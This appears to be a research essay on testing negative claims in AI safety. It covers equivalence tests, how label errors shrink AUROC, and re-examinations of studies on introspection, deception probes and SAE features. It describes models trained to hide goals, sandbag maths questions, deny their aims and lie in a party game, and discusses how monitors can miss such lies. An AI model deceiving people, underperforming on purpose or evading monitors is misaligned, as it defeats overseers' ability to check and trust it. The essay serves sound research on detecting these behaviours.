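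This was a good reason not to test for a difference, but an equivalence test on the same families would have been more promising. A power of 0.35 implies a standard error of about 0.013. With a margin of 0.05, the study would have had about a 75% chance of showing that accuracy is below 0.55 if the true value is 0.52, and more than a 95% chance if it is 0.50. Sion would still have needed to justify that margin and include a control with an accuracy as low as 0.55.

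### Asking a model whether something changed

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports a far tighter bound, using the model's own testimony as the instrument. Ferrara altered a model's activations while it processed a benchmark question, then asked it whether anything in its computation had changed. In matched sham runs, the model got the same question with nothing altered. If models can report on their internal states, they should answer "changed" more often after a real alteration than after a sham one. This matters for safety because some forms of oversight rely on what models say about themselves.

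Ferrara tested eight open-weight models, and the largest set of trials came from two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Across 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, AUROC was about 0.5007. Ferrara set no margin in advance and instead reports an exclusion bound. The data exclude an advantage of 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, or an AUROC of 0.5015 (p < 0.0001).

The study had two positive controls. In the first, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of the Qwen model to report alterations and tested it on 100 altered runs and 100 sham runs, with directions not used in training. It made no errors. The paper reports this as d′ = 5.15, where d′ is the distance in standard deviations between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after both are converted to a normal scale. A perfect score would make d′ infinite, so the formula replaces 100% with 99.5% and 0% with 0.5%. This makes 5.15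 the highest value possible with 100 trials of each kind.

For the second, Ferrara trained a linear probe on the activations of the two main models. At the altered layer, it detected altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy on 48 held-out examples. It made no errors at the later layers tested. The activations therefore contained information about whether a run had been altered, and in Mistral this was true right up to the last layers before the answer.

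These controls rule out a broken answer parser and an alteration that leaves no trace, but the signals in both are far stronger than the bound. The fine-tuned model's AUROC is 0.5 above chance, more than 300 times the 0.0015 that Ferrara excludes. That model also had different weights and had been trained on examples to answer this question. The controls don't test whether a model without that training would change its answer if it detected the alteration only weakly.

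### A bound that rests on about twenty answers

The reported precision is suspiciously high. For a score that varies freely, the usual formula, √(1/(6n)), gives a standard error of 0.0039 with n = 11,216 examples per class. With that standard error, the data would exclude AUROCs above about 0.507. Ferrara's p-values imply a standard error of about 0.0002, almost twenty times smaller.

The reason is that the models nearly always gave the same answer. For yes-or-no answers,

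AUROC = 0.5 + (H − F)/2

where H is the share of "changed" answers after a real alteration and F is the share after a sham. A pair in which both answers agree contributes nothing to H − F. If k of the n pairs disagree, the standard error is about √k/(2n), and a standard error of 0.0002 means that k is about 20. In the remaining 11,200 or so pairs, the model's answer was the same whether or not its activations had been altered.

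In the paper's smaller set of trials, Qwen reported no change on all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs that gave a usable answer. Mistral reported a change on 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs.

An output that never varies passes any equivalence test. Every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is exactly 0.5, the standard error is zero and the interval fits inside any margin. Ferrara warns elsewhere in the paper that a zero-width interval reflects a lack of variation and is not a precise estimate of zero. Some uncertainty remains even when the answer is constant. Seeing no "changed" answers in 94 altered runs only rules out a rate above 3.1%, and so an AUROC above about 0.516.

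Readers can quickly check any published AUROC by comparing its reported standard error with √(1/(6n)). A much smaller reported error needs an explanation. Pairing can legitimately reduce the error, because it cancels whatever two runs on the same question share, but here the paired scores would have to correlate at about 0.997 to explain the difference. Researchers can save readers this work by reporting how many pairs differ.

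The bound is also much smaller than the effect of one scoring decision. Some answers were unreadable, more often after a real alteration than after a sham, and Ferrara dropped those pairs. Counting unreadable answers as "no change" instead moves d′ from 0.004 to −0.122. At these answer rates, a d′ of −0.122 corresponds to an AUROC about 0.02 below 0.5, a difference more than ten times the bound. Ferrara reports both d′ values and says the sign of neither supports a claim.

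Qwen also stated how confident it was in each answer. On the runs where it always said that nothing had changed, its average confidence was 0.86 after a sham and 0.62 after a real alteration. As a score for detecting alterations, confidence had an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). Qwen's confidence therefore carried some information about the alteration, even though the answer in the same reply carried none.

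Ferrara picked this result as the largest of eight without correcting for the choice. Multiplying its p-value by eight would still leave it below 0.01 if the reports were independent, but the 190 reports come from only 24 benchmark questions, each repeated under different settings. Ferrara resampled single reports, so the interval may well be too narrow. The drop in confidence could also come from general damage to the model's processing that the model isn't aware of, though a monitor could use the drop either way. *Introspection or entropy* raises the same doubt about Anthropic's experiments, in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept on about 20% of trials.

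Ferrara has since corrected the interpretation in *OWMI*, the documentation for the study's software. Ferrara first treated 0.647 as evidence that the model's confidence tracked whether its answer was right. But the model always answered "no change", so it was right on exactly the sham runs, and the two measurements were the same number. Ferrara now limits the main negative result to the yes-or-no answer.

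The negative claim is well supported for someone who reads only that answer. At the layer tested and with this wording of the question, these two models' answers give practically no information about whether their activations were altered. The models might still be able to report such changes in another form. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues found that an open-weight model's ability to detect injected concepts was latent and depended on the prompt. Of the five meanings a negative claim can have, Ferrara's bound supports only the one about a single score.

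A better test would use a graded readout, such as the probability that the model gives to "yes" before it answers. On 11,216 pairs, an AUROC of 0.5007 for that score would exclude values above about 0.507, or above a somewhat lower limit if the analysis used the pairing. This bound would come from a score that could have varied, and though several times looser than the published one, it would still be far below the level at which a monitor becomes useful.

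## Errors in the labels

Ferrara knew which runs had been altered because the study's own software had altered them. Labels for deception are much less certain because they depend on what a model believes, which researchers have to infer from its behaviour.

### How wrong labels shrink an association

Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled "deceptive" are honest, and a share b of those labelled "honest" are deceptive. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the signal, so a mislabelled answer has the same distribution of scores as any other answer of its true kind. Let A be the AUROC that correct labels would give. Drawing one answer from each labelled group produces one of four combinations:

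| Drawn from the "deceptive" group | Drawn from the "honest" group | How often | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Honest | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Honest | Honest | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Honest | Deceptive | ab | 1 − A |

The observed AUROC is the average of the last column, weighted by the third. Subtracting 0.5 from every entry removes the two middle rows and leaves

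observed AUROC − 0.5 = [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab](A − 0.5) = (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved this result for any scoring rule in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the factor is 0.7, so a true AUROC of 0.75 appears as 0.675. A study that rules out an observed AUROC more than 0.05 from chance therefore rules out only a true AUROC more than 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07, from chance. To rule out a true AUROC more than 0.05 from chance, the researcher has to test against an observed margin of 0.035, which raises the number of examples needed per class from 571 to about 1,165.

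The shares a and b can be very different from the labeller's error rates when deception is rare. Suppose 200 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, and a judge model catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The "deceptive" group then contains 200 deceptive transcripts and 998 honest ones, so a is 0.83. On these labels, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score about 0.575.

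Label errors distort detection rates at strict thresholds even more than they distort AUROC. A perfect probe scores every deceptive answer above every honest one. If a is again 0.2 and b is 0.1, its measured AUROC is 0.85. But 10% of the "honest" group is then mislabelled deceptive answers, and these get the group's highest scores. A threshold that flags 1% of the group therefore catches only a tenth of deceptive answers. The measured detection rate is lower still, at 8%, because only 80% of the "deceptive" group is really deceptive. A negative claim about detection at a 1% false-alarm rate therefore needs an "honest" group with far fewer than 1% of its labels wrong.

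Label errors are often related to the signal, and the formula can then be wrong in either direction. If a judge and the probe miss the same subtle lies, those lies are labelled honest and score low, so the probe looks better than it is. If the labels come from a model's written reasoning, a probe that catches lies the reasoning doesn't mention will seem to raise false alarms. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, 28% of pairs contain at least one mislabelled answer. If the probe could rank those pairs in any way, an observed AUROC of 0.5 would be compatible with anything from 0.31 to 0.69 among the correctly labelled answers.

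In general, researchers cannot work out the error rates a and b from the mislabelled data alone, so they need an audit. If they check 100 answers from each group and find 20 and 10 errors, the upper 95% limits on a and b are about 0.29 and 0.18. At those limits, an observed bound of 0.05 allows a true effect of about 0.09.

The auditor also needs more information than the original labeller had. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 label the individual steps of agents' tasks as serving a hidden side task, benign or undecidable. When they asked it the identical question again, it kept 95–97% of its labels. When they showed it the full transcript and the agent's reasoning, it kept 83% on a representative sample and 52% on steps chosen to be hard. Repeating a judgment measures consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. (Most of the changes concerned steps that it had first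 called undecidable, and such steps are rare in the full dataset.)

### Why confident labels for deception are scarce

The formula assumes that every answer has a true label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers often can't tell what the true label is for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. They say the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategically deceptive.

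Some misleading behaviour is closer to a reflex than a plan. An opossum that plays dead isn't reasoning about what its predator believes, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be reasoning about what they believe either. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The summaries look the same whether it planned this or simply acquired a habit.

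Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false answer should be labelled deceptive. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its own ramrod posture, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess who would write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers. In an early version of a test called Harm Pressure, a user says that a correct answer will help to build a bioweapon and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which suggests that it was not trying to deceive the user.

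A prompt can also change what a model believes, yet researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume that it persists in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK persona. If Gemini had sincerely believed that it was Qwen, the label "deceptive" would have been wrong, and a probe that detected no deception would have been right.

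They consider five workarounds and judge each useful but insufficient:

| Workaround | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intent | The label still depends on a belief, and role-play and reflexes remain ambiguous |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honest |
| Fine-tune a known belief into a model | Researchers must still check that the model holds the belief |
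| Study deception that arises naturally | Real cases have more possible explanations |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises | It might, but nobody can test this without examples of strategic deception |

Doubt about the labels weakens both positive and negative claims about a probe. A probe that fails on MASK may have missed deception, or the responses labeled deceptive may not have been deceptive.

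### Later attempts to verify beliefs

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of open-weight models trained to deceive and found that none offered enough evidence of what the models believed to support high-confidence claims. They then trained 13 reasoning models whose beliefs could be checked. One assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The median AUROC of a standard activation probe fell from 0.91 on models told to lie to 0.75 on the trained models. A judge that read the models' reasoning did best, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to select the examples.

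Cooney and colleagues also audited a later version of Harm Pressure, in which a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless wordings. A model without refusal training disagreed with 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones, mostly because the question bank seems to contain many errors. If every disagreement were a real and unrelated error, the factor would be 0.53, and a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear as 0.63. This is probably too pessimistic, because a model that consistently gives the answer key's wrong answer may believe it, and would then still be lying when it switched to a different answer under pressure. Cooney and colleagues say they are uncertain how much the disagreements affect published results.

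Hollinsworth and colleagues responded to Smith and colleagues by using the first workaround. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself shows whether a statement is false, for example because a model contradicts a tool result it has just read. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, which would barely change an AUROC. The estimate treats another model's verdicts as the truth, so it misses any errors the labels share with those verdicts. It also applies only to the training data. Their hardest tests used lies that can't be identified from the transcript, and those labels again depended on what a model believed.

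### A probe that missed one model's lies

In one of those tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven models from Cooney and colleagues and trained an eighth. Each model pursues a hidden goal and denies having it. They asked each model about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about the other models' goals, where a denial is honest. They kept only the lies in which the model's reasoning revealed the goal, then removed the reasoning before the probe read the activations.

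The probe's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.997 on seven of the models. It was 0.63 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.71, from 282 lies and 277 honest denials) on the eighth, which deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English but not in Spanish. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it without any lead-up.

Two pieces of evidence support this. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also had its lowest AUROC of the eight models on this one, at 0.80. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained a maths question that the model had deliberately got wrong. Both checks covered all eight models, not just the one on which the probe had done badly.

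The oracle's result partly counts against their explanation, because the oracle scored 0.17 higher than the probe on the same answers and labels. Label errors unrelated to either score would shrink both AUROCs' margins above 0.5 by the same factor. Since the oracle's true AUROC can't exceed 1, that factor is at least 0.6, so the probe's true AUROC is at most about 0.72, sampling error aside. That is still well below the probe's results on the other models. The model's own stated odds of having answered truthfully also scored higher than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.72.

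However, 0.5 may be the wrong baseline. The eighth model, which the researchers trained themselves, promotes a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and behaves normally for free ones. One line in the prompt specifies the customer type, so denying this goal is a lie only with enterprise customers. The probe separated denials of this goal from denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers. The AUROC was still 0.745 for free customers, where neither kind of denial was a lie. The probe apparently picked up on the topic of the question or some trace of the goal in the model's weights. Something similar could explain the oracle's 0.80 on the maths model.

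The rise to 0.93 also has another possible explanation. The conversations with lies all contained a deliberately wrong maths answer, while those with honest denials contained ordinary answers on other subjects. The probe then read the model's activations on the question "Did you respond truthfully?", so it may have detected the wrong answer rather than the lie about the goal. Putting the same wrong maths answer before both kinds of denial would help show which one it detected.

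Cooney and colleagues reported that, on 94% of new maths questions, their maths models reasoned about underperforming. That is good evidence that a model holds the belief while doing maths, but weaker evidence that it does so in a conversation without maths. The AUROC of 0.63 therefore can't support a claim that the probe misses this model's lies, but Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't shown that the model wasn't lying.

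### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Even when every label is correct, it can be unclear what a probe has learned from them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the letter.

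Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. In those conversations, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. A probe trained to predict the prescribed answer would get identical labels and be the identical probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for one label it ranks wrongly for the other:

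AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

If the probe has learned the prescribed answer, then "truth" is the wrong label on every rival trial. This is the attenuation formula with a = b = 1, so the factor is −1, and a probe that tracks the prescribed answer perfectly appears perfectly inverted.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on allies averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. But probes trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The probes trained on both audiences had to rank the truth correctly for each, so they couldn't just be the first probes with the sign reversed.

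An AUROC of 0.006 is easy to notice, and a test with both a lower and an upper limit would catch it. But a test set that mixes ally and rival trials could hide the problem completely. If the probe's scores depended only on the prescribed answer, equal numbers of each kind of trial would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and with enough trials an equivalence test would support the claim that the probe doesn't track the truth. That claim would be correct for the probe, but the activations would still track the truth.

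Checking the probe on new honest conversations doesn't reveal errors in its training labels. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, and compared a probe retrained for each version with one trained on a single reference version. On one version, both probes were 100% accurate in honest conversations with allies. With rivals, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe had 0.986.

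The study has several limits:

- The successful probes had about twice as many training examples as the others, and theirs included labelled lies, which a laboratory may not have for a model it hasn't yet caught.
- The prompt states the bit, so the probes may be reading a stored copy of the input. When the model had to infer the bit, probes could still recover it at deeper layers of some models, but none of those models lied reliably.
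- Pushing Gemma's activations along the recovered direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little sign that the model uses it.
- Aliasing doesn't always invert a probe. In two models that gave rivals a constant answer, probes trained on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Jayabahu didn't re-examine earlier failures, such as the average AUROC of 0.376 that Taufeeque and colleagues found in models trained by reinforcement learning. Aliasing could explain such results, but nobody has shown that it does.

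### Blaming the labels

If researchers can blame every failure on the labels, no result can count against a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues had good reasons to doubt one set of labels, but they looked for those reasons after seeing a low score, and researchers seldom investigate the labels when the score is high.

Selective checking can make a useless probe look good. Suppose a probe's scores have the same distribution for deceptive and honest answers. A researcher reviews the answers where the probe and the label disagree most, judges them ambiguous, and drops them. If this removes the lowest-scoring 10% of "deceptive" answers and the highest-scoring 10% of "honest" ones, the AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Dropping 20% of each raises it to 0.72. The researcher could defend each exclusion, because a determined reader can find some ambiguity in most transcripts.

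The remedy is to test the labels before scoring the probe, using a method independent of the probe, and to decide in advance what counts as passing and what follows from the result. Hollinsworth and colleagues did part of this in another experiment. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral runs, and then gave the model a hint designed to change that answer. For the maths model, the labels would have needed testing in the conversation where it denies its goal. For example, the researchers could have asked it a maths question after the denial and kept the conversation only if it still underperformed on purpose.

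Auditors who can't see the probe's scores should then estimate a and b from a random sample, so that the researcher can adjust the margin before running the equivalence test. If the labels pass and the probe fails, the failure is valid provided the positive control succeeded. If the labels fail, the result is inconclusive even if the probe did well. For a probe trained only on honest behaviour, the plan should also include test cases where the truth and the expected answer differ.

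Cooney and colleagues point out that this approach is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The examples that pass are lies that some method can detect. This seriously weakens a claim that a probe works, since the lies that matter most may be harder to detect. It is less of a problem for a claim that a probe fails. If the selected lies are easier to detect, missing them is stronger evidence of failure, although the claim then covers only lies of that kind.

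## Null claims re-tested in economics and cancer biology

Researchers in economics and cancer biology have applied equivalence tests to the numbers behind published null claims. They checked only whether the data exclude effects beyond a margin, not whether the instruments worked or the labels were right. A large share of the claims failed, even though the researchers chose wide margins, which make the test easier to pass.

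### 279 claims in 158 articles

Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, collected null claims, which state that an effect is absent or negligible, from the abstracts of five leading economics journals. One example, from an abstract about sorting economics students into tutorial groups by ability, is "High-ability students are unaffected." Fitzgerald started with 3,732 articles published since 2015, used software to rank their abstracts by how likely they were to contain a null claim, and read 2,987 of them, stopping after 50 irrelevant ones in a row. Keeping only articles from 2020 to 2023 left 287 candidates, and a closer reading reduced these to 158 articles with 279 null claims.

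About 40% of the 279 claims had the unqualified form "D has no effect on Y", and another 12% were worded as "no significant effect". Only ten were worded as no evidence of an effect. In all, 73% did not mention statistical significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence.

Fitzgerald could re-test only results that anyone can recompute from public data, which left 135 claims in 81 articles. These claims rested on 876 estimates, with a median of four per claim. Each estimate was a regression coefficient for the relationship between two variables, and more than 90% were non-significant.

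### How many estimates failed

Fitzgerald's two margins were 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome and a partial correlation of 0.1, both conventional thresholds for a small effect. These margins are generous for economics, where more than a quarter of published effects are weaker than a correlation of 0.1.

An estimate fails if its 90% interval extends past the margin. Fitzgerald calculated the share of failing estimates for each claim and then averaged those shares. The ranges in the table come from different ways of weighting claims and articles.

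| Margin, either side of zero | Average share of estimates that fail |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 36.1–38.5% |
| 0.618 standard deviations | 10.65% |
| 0.942 standard deviations | 5% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 60.9–63.3% |
| Correlation of 0.317 | 12.95% |
| Correlation of 0.616 | 5% |

In a survey of 62 researchers on a prediction platform, the median respondent would accept failure rates of at most 10.65% and 12.95% at the two original margins. Getting the actual rates that low would require treating a correlation of 0.317 as negligible, although it is stronger than nearly three-quarters of published effects in economics.

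The respondents did not expect the claims to meet their own standard. Their median predictions were 35.1% for the first margin, which was almost right, and 38.35% for the second, which was far too low. (Respondents who expected no difference between the margins answered only about the first, and Fitzgerald reused that answer for the second.)

Well over half of the failures at 0.2 standard deviations came from estimates that were too imprecise to pass, whatever their value. In slides from 2025, Fitzgerald reports that just over 39% of the 876 estimates failed at this margin. A quarter of all the estimates had a standard error of about 0.13 or more, so their 90% intervals extended at least 0.21 on either side, and they would have failed even if they had been exactly zero.

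Fitzgerald concludes that many of the null claims are likely false negatives, meaning that the effects are real and the studies missed them. But a failed equivalence test is inconclusive, and the median estimate was just 0.036 standard deviations in size. Many of these effects may well be negligible, but the studies were too imprecise to show it.

The failure rate for correlations is probably too high, so the rate of 36–39% is safer to quote. The median estimate came from 3,558 observations but had only 180 degrees of freedom, largely because statistical software counts clusters, such as villages, when observations within them are related. Fitzgerald's conversion to a correlation uses the degrees of freedom in place of the sample size. With 180, the 90% interval extends 0.12 either side of the estimate, so at least half of the estimates were bound to fail at a margin of 0.1. But by the design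 effect formula, 20 people from one village with a correlation of 0.2 carry about as much information as four independent people. The conversion counts them as one, which makes the effect and its standard error both about twice as large as they should be.

### Eleven replications that counted as successes

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated published laboratory experiments, including 15 effects that it treated as null results. By one of its criteria, a null result was successfully replicated if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 pairs met this criterion. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers can almost always meet it by making the replication small enough.

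In one pair, the original and the replication each had a sample size of three. Both found large effects, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.07. The effects must have pointed in opposite directions, because combining the two studies gave a p-value of 0.9. The replication still counted as a success by this criterion, because neither study's result was statistically significant.

Pawel and colleagues re-tested all 15 pairs with a margin of 0.74 standard deviations, which is labeled "liberal" in the published classification they took it from. For a probe with normally distributed scores, that margin corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70. They required both studies in a pair to pass, and four pairs did. None of these four was among the 11 successes, so each pair met exactly one of the two criteria.

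| Sample sizes | p-values for a difference | p-values for equivalence | Bayes factors in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.15 and 0.07 | 0.75 and 0.88 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
| 34 and 61 | 0.87 and 0.06 | 0.06 and 0.04 | 5 and 4.1 |
| 20 and 84 | 0.54 and 0.02 | both below 0.001 | 10 and 2.6 |
| 514 and 1,153 | 0.06 and below 0.001 | both below 0.001 | 8.1 and about 0.001 or less |

Three of the four pairs that passed came from a single paper, and the last row of the table shows one of them. With samples of 514 and 1,153, these studies were precise enough to detect effects well inside the margin, which is why they failed the project's criterion. The original studies in the 11 "successful" pairs had a median sample size of 12 and a maximum of 34.

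Only one pair, with samples of 34 and 61, had Bayes factors above 3 in both studies. It had narrowly failed the equivalence test, so no pair passed under both methods. The three precise pairs failed on Bayes factors because their data are inconsistent with an effect of exactly zero.

With any margin up to one standard deviation, fewer than half of the pairs pass. Pawel and colleagues would have needed a margin of more than two standard deviations to match the project's count of 11 successes. A probe whose scores differed by two standard deviations between cases with and without the property would have an AUROC of 0.92.

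At a reviewer's suggestion, they also re-tested four pairs from replication projects in psychology and experimental philosophy, with a margin of 0.2 on a transformed correlation scale. The criteria again gave conflicting results for all four. Three pairs were non-significant in both studies but failed the equivalence test, and the fourth passed it although its replication was significant. The Bayes factors for those three favoured no effect. However, the prior for the alternative put about 62% of its weight on correlations stronger than 0.76, and a correlation of zero can easily fit the data better than correlations that strong.

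### Borrowed margins and what the authors meant

Both re-tests used conventional margins, chosen after the original studies were finished. Fitzgerald concedes that such margins suit a survey of a whole literature but are not generally valid for individual questions. A failed re-test in this sample is therefore weak evidence against any particular article.

The objection matters less for the overall failure rates, though, because the margins seem to be too wide rather than too narrow. Fitzgerald compared the margins with ten statistically significant effects from well-known studies, such as the effects of industrial robots on employment and of cash transfers on spending. Five of the ten were smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. One of these, at 0.1, was the effect of an education subsidy on whether Kenyan girls reached eighth grade. Economists who care about effects that small would need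 a narrower margin, and even more estimates would fail.

The objection does count against the claims that passed. One reviewer asked whether 0.74 standard deviations was an appropriate margin for the four successful pairs in cancer biology. Pawel and colleagues agreed that an effect of that size is not negligible in many contexts, and referred to their results for other margins. The three large pairs would probably pass with a much stricter margin, but whether many smaller studies passed would depend on a margin that nobody had justified for them.

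For future studies, Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or people affected by the decision for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and using the median answer as the margin. Registering a margin in advance isn't enough, since a researcher who wants a null result can register a wide one. A safety researcher could ask the people who review a monitor's alarms the same question.

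Of the 279 claims, 22% were about one direction only, such as "D has no positive effect on Y". An estimate far below zero supports that claim but fails a test with limits on both sides, which probably raised the failure rate somewhat. This can't explain most of the failures, because Fitzgerald found that the failure rates stayed well above what respondents would accept even after removing every estimate that was significantly different from zero.

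Another objection is that authors who write "no effect" may mean only that they did not detect one. In one of Fitzgerald's examples, Bessone and colleagues helped about 400 people in Chennai sleep longer at night. They reported that the extra sleep had "no detectable effects on cognition, productivity, decision making, or well being". Read literally, this means only that the study did not detect an effect. But in the same sentence they present the result as contrary to expert predictions and a large body of sleep research, and failing to detect an effect would not contradict either. Some authors surely do intend the weaker meaning, but Fitzgerald cites studies in which readers, including statisticians, took non-significant results to mean that there was no effect.

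A reviewer made a similar complaint about the cancer biology re-test, calling its main point "rather obvious", doubting that the mistake was common, and finding it a little uncharitable to single out one of the project's five criteria. Pawel and colleagues replied that three prominent replication projects had made the mistake, and that their paper also described the other criteria. Those criteria gave success rates between 67% and 80%. However, small samples make them easier to meet too, because wide intervals overlap more often, so their agreement with the singled-out criterion gives little reassurance.

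### What carries over to probe studies

Probe studies also suffer from small samples. The claim that a probe does not track deception, based on 40 answers, would narrowly fail even at the margin that Pawel and colleagues used, because the upper end of its 90% interval is an AUROC of about 0.702. Like most of the claims in economics, it is also stated without qualification, so readers can't tell how little the study could exclude.

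Probe researchers could also easily fall into the habit of supporting one claim with several weak results. A paper might report non-significant results at four layers, much as the median claim in economics rested on four estimates. If all four results come from the same 40 answers, together they are nearly as inconclusive as any one alone.

The main difference between these fields and safety research is how easily researchers can get more data. An economist who studies the effects of democracy can't create more countries, and a cancer biologist has to pay for every additional animal. A safety researcher can often have a model write thousands more answers overnight. A researcher who stops at 40 answers when testing a probe on instructed lies could usually have collected more, and has little excuse for publishing an inconclusive result as a null. The excuse is better when the study needs naturally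 occurring deception, specially trained models or labels that take an expert hours to check.

When examples are easy to generate, null claims are also more likely to pass a re-test they should fail. In economics, many estimates failed because their intervals were too wide, but a probe study with 10,000 answers from a handful of templates may pass only because its interval doesn't account for the clustering. Re-tests of claims about probes therefore can't rely on the published interval alone.

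The consequences of error may differ too. Fitzgerald's respondents would, on average, tolerate a false negative rate in leading journals about 4.6 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. A laboratory that switches off a monitor because of a null result probably has more to fear from a false negative, so it should want a failure rate below the 11–13% those researchers would accept.

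## Published negative claims in safety research, examined again

Anyone with a calculator can re-test claims about probes and features in the same way. The claims below come from papers published in 2025 and 2026 and concern deception, answer quality and harm. They are hand-picked, so the share that fails can't be generalized to the whole field. None of the claims, as worded, specifies a smallest effect of interest, so the verdicts use a margin of 0.10 AUROC on either side of 0.5. Few laboratories would use a probe with an AUROC of only 0.60. A narrower margin would make more of the claims inconclusive.

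### Features labelled "deception"

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote the transcript of a party game in which hidden Fascists try to get their leader elected president. A language model takes over as the Fascist Leader in round six, when the other players demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

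The researchers then used GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs, to examine Gemma 2, one of these models. A language model had labeled the SAE features. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The researchers conclude in the abstract that approaches based on such labels "fail to detect or control behavioral deception".

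Neither the main text nor the appendix states how many transcripts they inspected. They ran between 2 and 30 games per model. Even if Gemma 2 had played 30 and a feature had been silent in every one, the data would exclude only activation rates above about 10%. The games are also far from independent, since they are all versions of one scripted game. (The researchers also checked some examples from an earlier study of insider trading.)

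A bigger problem is that the paper has no honest answers to compare with the lies. The secrecy feature may have been active because the prompt is full of secret roles, and if so, it would be active on honest answers too. And a deception feature that is inactive on 80% of lies would still be an excellent alarm if it were never active on honest answers. The researchers could easily make the comparison by telling the model that it is a Liberal and leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged. The model would presumably still claim to be a Liberal, but the claim would now be true.

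DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering, which means raising or lowering a feature while the model writes. They steered more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying about its role. As a control, they steered a feature for bananas and stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least one easy topic.

Failed steering is evidence about whether the model uses these features to lie, but a monitor needs to know whether they are active when it lies. Even as evidence about use it is weak, because the paper doesn't report how many runs each feature got. If each got one, and suppressing a feature cut the rate of lying from 100% to 50%, that run would still have shown a lie half the time. Ruling out a drop to 70% takes nine lies in a row per feature, and ruling out a drop to 90% takes 29, or 2,900 games for 100 features.

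The appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying but left the text barely coherent. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Turning up a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had not lied before. This last feature affects lying in the direction its label suggests, so the claim that labelled features give no control over deception is too strong on the paper's own evidence. The researchers call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that features for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them disrupts both.

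### Sparse autoencoders without the labels

*The Secret Agenda* calls current safety tools "blind" in its subtitle, but it tested only a few SAE features, chosen by their labels. An SAE has thousands of other features, and a probe can use all of them even if no one knows what they mean.

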